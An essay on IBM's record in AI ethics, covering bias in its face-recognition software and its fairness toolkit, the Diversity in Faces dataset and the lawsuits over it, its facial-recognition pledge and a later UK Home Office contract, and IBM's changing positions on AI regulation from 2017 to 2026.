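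IBM then tested the new version on its own copy of the benchmark and reported an error rate of 3.46 percent for darker-skinned women. When outside researchers repeated the original test in August 2018, they got 16.97 percent. IBM had counted only answers with a confidence score of at least 99 percent, while the researchers had counted the software's best guess for every face it detected. In the 2017 test, confidence scores had been lowest for darker-skinned women, so IBM's cut-off probably removed many of the mistakes. Even by the researchers' figures, IBM had halved its error rate for this group in little over a year. Microsoft had improved much more, cutting the gap in error rates between its best and worst groups from 20.8 percentage points to 1.5, while IBM's gap fell from 34.4 to 16.7.

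### What IBM's tools can detect

In September 2018 IBM announced a tool that checks AI decisions, such as the refusal of a loan, for unintended bias (Fortune, 2018). IBM researchers also released a free toolkit for programmers. *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018) lists more than 71 measures of bias and nine methods for reducing it by changing the training data, the learning process or the finished predictions.

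The user has to tell the toolkit which groups to compare, which of them has historically been better off and which outcome counts as good. It can then do the arithmetic. Say 100 men and 100 women apply for a loan, and 60 of the men and 45 of the women would repay it. A model that predicted this perfectly would approve exactly those people. Two of the toolkit's measures would disagree about it:

- **Statistical parity difference** is the approval rate for women minus the rate for men. Here it is 0.45 − 0.60 = −0.15, so the model looks biased against women.
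- **Equal opportunity difference** makes the same comparison, but only among people who would repay. The model approves all of them, so the difference is 1 − 1 = 0 and it looks fair.

The bank could bring the first figure to zero only by turning away men who would repay or lending to women who would not. Software cannot decide whether the bank should do this. Bellamy and colleagues acknowledge that no single measure is best in every context, and that users have to choose according to their expertise and view of the world.

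The toolkit also depends on existing records. A lender that doesn't know its applicants' race can't use the toolkit to look for racial bias. If loan officers wrongly marked women as bad risks, and the bank treats those marks as the truth, a model that repeats the mistake can pass the second test. The first version handled tables of data and not images, but for face software this was a smaller obstacle than the lack of data on skin type, which Buolamwini and Gebru had to get a dermatologist to supply. *FairCompass* (2023) criticizes such toolkits more broadly for concentrating on statistics and often neglecting the social setting in which people use a system.

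### A million faces

IBM's 2018 principles commit it to testing its systems for bias and finding new data sets to improve them. In January 2019 IBM Research released one such data set, Diversity in Faces, which contains measurements taken from nearly a million photographs. Merler, Ratha and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity in Faces*, explain that in six of eight earlier collections more than 80 percent of the faces were lighter-skinned. To give researchers a way to measure how varied a collection is, they used ten methods from the scientific literature to record features such as the distances between points on a face, its symmetry, its skin colour and the person's apparent age and sex.

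The photographs came from a public list of 100 million that Yahoo, which then owned the photo-sharing site Flickr, published in 2014. IBM downloaded only those with a Creative Commons licence, which lets others reuse a picture under stated conditions. Merler and colleagues chose this source partly because they had to respect copyright and privacy law.

In March 2019 NBC News reported that IBM had used pictures without asking the photographers or the people in them. Raicu writes in *Diverse Faces, Diverse Lenses* that some of the photographers were surprised and disconcerted, though NBC also found some who were glad to help make AI more accurate. Jessamyn West, a librarian in Vermont, discovered that IBM had used her snapshot of a friend's family eating ice cream. She said in CBS News' *If Your Image Is Online, It Might Be Training Facial-Recognition AI* that she would have felt differently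 "if anybody had asked at all".

West had chosen a licence for her photos, but her friend's two small daughters had no say. *IBM Diversity in Faces* (Harvey, 2021) reports that "party", "family", "wedding" and "friends" were among the ten most common tags in the sample it analysed. If data belongs to its creator, a snapshot belongs to whoever took it, and the children in it have no more say than the patients in a hospital's records.

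IBM allowed people to opt out, but made it hard. They had to email links to the pictures they wanted removed, and IBM published no list of the pictures it had. NBC built a search tool to help people find theirs. One person asked IBM to delete more than a thousand images and it deleted four, according to Biometric Update's *Report questions ethics of image collection for AI facial biometric training datasets*. Deletion also would not remove the copies IBM had already shared, and about 250 organisations had asked for access by then. IBM could have offered a search tool itself. The same month, the chipmaker Nvidia released one that let people check whether its own collection of 70,000 Flickr portraits included their pictures.

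IBM responded that fairness in face recognition matters, that it had used only public material and that it had restricted access to verified researchers. Price (2019) prints the defence in full in *Millions of Flickr Photos Were Scraped to Train Facial Recognition Software*. IBM also said the project was for research, not commercial purposes, according to Axios' *IBM trained facial recognition using Flickr images*. In *IBM’s Facial Recognition Database* (2019), the health lawyer David Harlow objected to NBC's headline, arguing that IBM had not "scraped" the photographs, which were licensed.

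Harlow was right about the licences, but they settle only whether the pictures could be copied. Ryan Merkley, then head of Creative Commons, said the licences were "not designed as a tool to protect privacy". The better argument for IBM is that face software was failing darker-skinned women and that fixing it takes many faces. But IBM could still have asked people for their consent. Researchers used to pay volunteers and get their signed consent, and stopped because taking pictures from the internet was quicker. Asking would have cost IBM money and probably made the collection smaller.

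Kelly had once led IBM Research, and the software in *Gender Shades* carried the Watson name. There is no evidence that he made the decisions about either, or about the weather app.

### The Illinois lawsuits

By January 2020, the download link for Diversity in Faces was gone from IBM's website. That month Steven Vance, an Illinois photographer, sued IBM under a state law that requires companies to get consent before they collect biometric data such as face measurements. In *Vance v. International Business Machines Corporation*, he asked the court to order IBM to delete the data, get it back from everyone who had received it and pay $5,000 for each violation. A federal judge let most of the claims go ahead that September, according to Biometric Update's *Six of eight claims in IBM biometric data privacy suit upheld*.

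Inside Privacy's *What the Diversity in Faces Litigation Means for Biometric Technologies* reports that both sides agreed to dismiss the case against IBM. Vance and another Illinois resident, Tim Janecyk, also sued companies that had obtained the dataset. Microsoft and Amazon won in 2022 because the law doesn't apply outside Illinois and they had done nothing significant with the data there. Biometric Update's *Google settles biometric data privacy lawsuit over attempts to weed out bias* reports that Google won a dismissal in March 2024, faced an amended complaint and then settled on undisclosed terms. No court made a final ruling on whether a company trying to reduce bias may measure people's faces without asking them.

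### Leaving facial recognition, and coming back

Critics of facial recognition wanted more than better accuracy. MIT Media Lab quotes Buolamwini's warning that authoritarian governments could abuse even a flawless system. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM's new chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to the US Congress that the company would no longer offer general-purpose facial recognition. Citing the company's principles, he said IBM opposed using such technology for mass surveillance, racial profiling or violations of human rights. Kelly was still at IBM, but there is no sign that he made the decision.

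In 2023, well after Kelly had retired, IBM signed a £54.7 million contract to build a biometric matching system for Britain's Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration and policing. Wilding's *IBM promised to back off facial recognition* found that the plans began with fingerprints, then added face matching for immigration and finally for the police. The contract was for five years, with options for up to three more, according to UKAuthority's *Home Office picks IBM for biometrics matcher*.

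An IBM spokesman, Imtiaz Mufti, denied any conflict with the 2020 commitments. He told Wilding that the system was not general-purpose and would not be used for mass surveillance. It would help officials identify suspects from stored fingerprints and photographs, and it could not take in video, which would normally be needed to pick a face out of a crowd.

That is a real difference from cameras that scan a street, but the British system still compares one face with a whole database. In September 2020, IBM itself had called this "one-to-many" matching the type most likely to be used for mass surveillance and racial profiling. Mufti's answer therefore depends heavily on the words "general purpose". If a system built for one ministry doesn't count as general purpose, IBM could keep its promise and still sell custom versions of the kind of facial recognition it thought most dangerous. Few people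 who read Krishna's letter in 2020 would have understood the promise that way.

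## Precision regulation and the Rome Call

In 2017 IBM saw little need for new AI laws. Its government-affairs staff used slides in 2017 and 2018 to warn that over-regulation "freezes innovation", and suggested research funding and job training instead. "Society will decide which companies it trusts," IBM told its audience. That approach is reasonable for a bank choosing a supplier, but it does little for a patient, who has no say in which software the hospital buys.

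By January 2020, the company had changed its position. On January 21, it formally launched the IBM Policy Lab, an in-house think tank that had been running quietly since November, as VentureBeat reported. The same day, the lab's directors, Ryan Hagemann in Washington and Jean-Marc Leclerc in Brussels, published *Precision Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, in which they wrote, "It's past time to move from principles to policy."

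Chris Padilla, IBM's head of government affairs, explained IBM's call for AI regulation to Brody and Carville (2020) in *The next frontier in tech policy*. He said that if companies refused all rules or waited, governments would react to a future scandal with "more of a prescriptive, top-down regulation". The European Commission was weeks away from publishing its own plans. Google's chief executive had called for AI regulation two days before IBM did, according to CIO Dive.

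### What the paper asked for

Precision regulation means rules that vary with the risk of each use of AI and with a company's role. Hagemann and Leclerc divide companies into "providers", which supply research, tools and programming interfaces, and "owners", which train, control or operate the models in commercial use. If IBM sells a bank the tools and the bank trains its own credit model, IBM is the provider and the bank is the owner, though a company can be both.

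Each company would start by assessing its system's risk. It would consider how much harm the intended use could do, how far the system is automated and how heavily users rely on it. Its duties would then grow with the risk:

1. It appoints a lead AI ethics official, who answers for compliance. For high-risk uses, it also writes a detailed risk assessment that others could audit, and keeps it for a minimum period.
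2. It makes the purpose of its AI clear to consumers and businesses. It need not reveal source code or trade secrets, and low-risk uses may be exempt.
3. If its system makes recommendations that could significantly affect people, the system should be able to explain how and why it reached a particular conclusion. The company keeps records of its training data and gives users information about confidence and errors.
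4. It tests for bias before and after release, and fixes what it finds.

The paper names no penalty and no regulator to enforce any of this. It reports that 62 percent of Americans and 70 percent of Europeans prefer a "precision regulation approach" to technology, while under 10 percent want broad regulation. It doesn't print the survey question, and people tend to say yes to a word like "precision".

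### A restaurant chatbot and a cancer adviser

A chatbot that recommends restaurants can do little harm. Under the paper's proposal, the website that runs it would make a quick risk assessment and probably need to do nothing more. The website would not have to explain the chatbot's recommendations, and it might not have to tell users that they were talking to software.

Watson for Oncology would have faced much more regulation. IBM would count as a provider and, because it trained the system, also as an owner. Each hospital that operated Watson would be an owner too. The possible harm is severe. Automation is low, since a doctor makes the decision, but reliance varied widely. The Mongolian hospital followed Watson nearly every time, while the Danish one dropped it. Under the paper's approach, the same product would count as riskier in Ulaanbaatar than in Copenhagen. Including reliance in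 the assessment of risk is one of the paper's best ideas, because a bad recommendation is most dangerous where nobody can spot it.

The duty to explain would have helped Taewoo Kang, the Korean surgeon who couldn't find out why Watson suggested a taxane. IBM would also have had to keep records showing that it had trained Watson on invented patients. But the paper doesn't say who would inspect these records, and the hospitals would have been no better informed if only IBM's own ethics official read them.

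### Kelly's promises as law

Kelly's name is not on the paper, and there is no sign that he helped write it. It still covers most of what he promised at Techonomy in 2017.

| Kelly's promise | Under the January 2020 paper |
|---|---|
| Clients own their data and the insights from them | Stays voluntary, since the paper has no rule on data ownership |
| IBM tells clients when it uses AI | Becomes a duty for riskier uses, owed to consumers as well as businesses |
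| IBM tells them how and where it trained the AI | Becomes a duty to keep records, with no clear duty to publish them |
| IBM shows how the AI reached a decision | Becomes a duty wherever the decision could significantly affect someone |

Explanation gains the most. In its 2018 principles IBM had offered only "firm support" for policies on the subject, and here it described one.

Bias testing, which made headlines in January 2020, was not among Kelly's four promises. Hagemann and Leclerc were also less willing to put it into law than any other demand. They wrote that companies could meet it without governments "creating new and potentially cumbersome AI-specific regulatory requirements". Governments would instead bring companies together to agree on standards, help pay for test facilities and reward firms that adopted the standards voluntarily. One possible reward was a "safe harbor", or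 partial protection from legal liability.

A lender might certify its credit model to an agreed standard and still turn down women who would have repaid. The paper states explicitly that discrimination law would continue to forbid this. But the safe harbour might reduce what the lender owes the women, so the arrangement would be fair to them only if the standard were very good. Some measures in IBM's own fairness toolkit can give conflicting results for the same model, so a lender could quite easily pass a badly chosen standard.

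### The Rome Call

Five weeks later, on 28 February 2020, Kelly signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics for IBM. The Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body that advises the pope, had drafted the document with feedback from IBM and Microsoft. The other original signatories were the academy's president, Microsoft's president Brad Smith, the head of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and an Italian minister, according to Rome Call's *The Call for AI Ethics was signed in Rome* (2022).

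The Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020) sets out six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. It proposes a "duty of explanation" and asks for new forms of regulation, especially for technologies that are more likely to affect human rights, such as facial recognition. IBM stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition in June 2020.

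In his statement for the signing, Kelly said AI could make the world healthier and more prosperous, but only if it was "shaped at the outset by human interests and values". He added that people have to choose carefully whom it will benefit. *In A.I., what would Jesus do?* (Kahn, 2020) reports that Kelly went further in a speech at the academy, where he said, "We don't simply hand over our technology to anyone who will pay for it." Kahn pointed out that neither IBM nor Microsoft had said whether it would police what customers ran on its cloud services. He also noted that the Rome Call had no means of enforcement and didn't specify whether explanations should be understandable to a system's makers, its users or the people it affects.

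That April, Kelly (2020) wrote in *A call for ethical use of artificial intelligence*, a *Boston Globe* article, that the effort should extend beyond the Vatican to leaders of "all the world's great religions", governments and "right-minded companies". The religious part has largely come about. Jewish and Muslim leaders signed in 2023, and leaders of eastern religions signed in 2024. IBM, which Kelly had left by then, also renewed its commitment in 2024. But inviting right-minded companies leaves out the ones people worry about, and only a law can bind a company that does not want to sign.

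Stuart Madnick, a professor of information technology at MIT, had a different objection. He told McCormick (2020), in *Vatican Advisory Group Issues Call for AI Ethics*, that perhaps nobody would oppose transparency, but two people who favour it may mean very different things by it. IBM's own documents support his point. In January 2017 the company used the word to mean disclosing when it used AI and how it had trained it. In the disclosure rule of its 2020 paper, transparency mainly meant making a system's purpose clear. In the Rome Call that Kelly signed, it means that AI systems must "in principle" be explainable. A company could satisfy any one of these and fail the other two. Madnick's objection weakens a pledge more than a law, because a court deciding a case must eventually settle on a meaning.

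### Did the proposal serve IBM?

Brody and Carville described the aim as rules stricter than industry might write on its own but milder than governments might impose. Padilla told them that meeting the standards could become a selling point and perhaps lower a company's legal liability.

Critics had already accused IBM of using regulation against its competitors. The dispute was about Section 230, a 1996 American law that makes it nearly impossible to sue a platform such as Facebook over what its users post. IBM had supported a 2018 exception for websites that knowingly helped sex traffickers. Axios' *IBM breaks with Google, Facebook to support sex-trafficking bill* reported that Google and Facebook had lobbied against it. In July 2019 Hagemann proposed that platforms should keep their protection only if they took "reasonable care" to prevent unlawful uses. He called this "precision regulation",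 six months before IBM applied the phrase to AI.

The change would have had very little effect on IBM. Nix (2019), in *IBM Joins Call to Trim Liability Shield for Google, Facebook*, reported that it would mostly affect social media. The New York Times' *IBM, Marriott and Mickey Mouse Take On Tech’s Favorite Law* (2020) reported that it would cover Instagram but not a cloud provider like IBM. Daphne Keller, a Stanford law lecturer and former Google lawyer, told the Times that some companies wanted to constrain the big platforms "for competitive reasons".

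The technology blog Techdirt was much harsher. Its article *IBM's Ridiculous Opportunism* (2019) argued that IBM would take on no new liability, would handicap rivals in AI and might then sell nervous platforms a content filter based on Watson. The claim about the filter was speculation. Techdirt had a stronger objection to the policy itself, which was that platforms would have to prove "reasonable care" in court, at great expense, and would delete lawful posts to avoid legal trouble.

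The AI paper would also burden some companies more than others. Its rules for whoever deploys AI would often apply to IBM's clients rather than IBM. IBM sells software for managing AI risks, so its clients' new duties could bring it business.

The proposal could be right even if some of its supporters had poor motives. Gretchen Peters, who campaigned against online crime, told the *Times* that if Disney or the hotel companies set up a meeting in Congress, "I'll come along".

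Splitting responsibility between providers and owners is sensible. A hospital knows its patients and IBM knows how it trained the model, so each should answer for what it controls. Risk-based rules would also fall heavily on banking and healthcare, which were IBM's own markets, and would not affect many consumer chatbots. This suggests that IBM did not propose them only to hurt consumer platforms.

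The paper is weakest where it relies on companies to judge themselves. They would rate their own risk and test for bias against voluntary standards, and they might get protection from lawsuits in return. These parts also suited IBM best, which suggests that its interests shaped the details more than the overall design.

### IBM's position after Kelly

IBM asked for firmer rules in May 2023, when its chief privacy officer, Christina Montgomery, testified to a US Senate subcommittee alongside OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In *Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM*, Montgomery (2023) argued that Congress should regulate the uses of AI. A wrench can assemble a desk or an aeroplane, she said, but the rules for those products are not mainly about wrenches. She described calls to regulate generative AI apart from its applications as "a serious error" and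 saw no need for the six-month pause that some people wanted.

Her proposals went beyond the 2020 paper. The government would give clear guidance on which uses were high-risk, leaving companies less room to decide. It would *require* companies to assess the impact of high-risk systems, including testing them for bias. Developers would also have to disclose information about their training data, which is close to Kelly's third promise.

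In her written *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery* that June, Montgomery (2023) added the conditions that federal law should override state laws on similar matters, that agencies should enforce the rules, and that individuals should not get a new right to sue. She also saw no need for a new liability framework for AI, though she maintained IBM's support for reforming Section 230.

By February 2025, with Donald Trump back in office, IBM was asking for much milder regulation. IBM's *RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), a submission to the US government that Montgomery also signed, asks for "light touch" requirements and a federal law that would override state laws. Impact assessments would be "voluntary", though Montgomery had wanted Congress to require them less than two years earlier. IBM also opposed making companies hire outside auditors.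 It still wanted people to know when they were dealing with AI and what datasets had trained it.

The 2020 paper proposed a binding rule that AI systems explain particular decisions, which was the promise Kelly had been firmest about. Neither the 2023 testimony nor the 2025 submission proposes such a rule.

Arvind Krishna, Rometty's successor as chief executive, has asked for even less. In Axios' *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna on AI policy* (2025), he regretted the failure of a Senate attempt to stop states from regulating AI. Asked what rules the federal government should impose, he named none and said that existing laws, such as those on mail fraud and consumer protection, could catch anyone who misused AI on purpose. But laws against fraud are not much use against unintended harms, such as when IBM's face software failed darker-skinned women or Watson gave bad cancer advice.

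According to Fox Business' *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna warns Washington must find 'Goldilocks' middle ground*, Krishna said in May 2026 that too many regulations would be "terrible" but too few might also turn out badly, and he asked for a "Goldilocks middle". He argued that regulators in banking, healthcare and telecoms already oversee how their industries use AI. In June, Krishna welcomed a Trump order on AI and cybersecurity in *IBM Statement on A.I. Executive Order* (2026). Axios described the order as "narrowed" in its headline, *IBM CEO backs Trump's narrowed AI executive order* (2026).

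IBM has accepted broader rules in Europe. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sorts uses of AI by risk, much as IBM had recommended. It also places duties on companies that make general-purpose models, regardless of how their customers use them. IBM was among the first 26 companies to sign the code of practice for those models, while Meta refused, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The code is voluntary, but it helps companies comply with a law that binds them whether or not they sign. IBM's signature therefore shows that it is willing to accept rules on models, but not necessarily that it wants them.

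### Regulating uses or models

According to Akin Gump's (2023) summary of his testimony at the 2023 hearing, Altman suggested that the government might license and test models above some threshold of capability, which was quite different from IBM's plan. Montgomery (2023) argued in *The Hill* that Congress should use existing agencies, "not create something new from scratch".

Three current proposals in Congress are much closer to Altman's approach. Hashim, Irwin and Ford reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (4 December 2026) that the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. MONITOR would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. None of the three would override stronger state laws. IBM has opposed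 a new regulator and rules on the technology itself, and has supported overriding state laws, so all three proposals conflict with its position on each point. The White House has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

Montgomery's wrench comparison works when the harm depends on the setting. The same language model can be harmless in a recipe app and dangerous in a cancer ward, so it makes sense to regulate its use in the ward. The comparison is weaker for tools that are dangerous in almost anyone's hands, such as explosives, which governments license before the buyer has used them.

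Some AI models may turn out to be dangerous in themselves, more like explosives than wrenches. Hashim and colleagues report that the National Security Agency urged "immediate" action to upgrade cryptography standards after new disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic. A model that could break widely used encryption would be dangerous before it had any customers, and a law about how customers use AI would not apply to it.

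IBM's side still has a serious argument that licences, which are expensive to get, could leave control of AI with a few large companies. Montgomery warned against this in *The Hill*. IBM also has an interest here, because it has invested heavily in open models that anyone can download and adapt. In 2025 it told the government that evidence of danger from such models was lacking, but conceded that new rules for foundation models "may be warranted at some point". A model that could break widely used encryption would surely warrant them. But a surgeon like Kang could not learn from a model's licence why the model had recommended a taxane, so Congress would need rules on uses as well.
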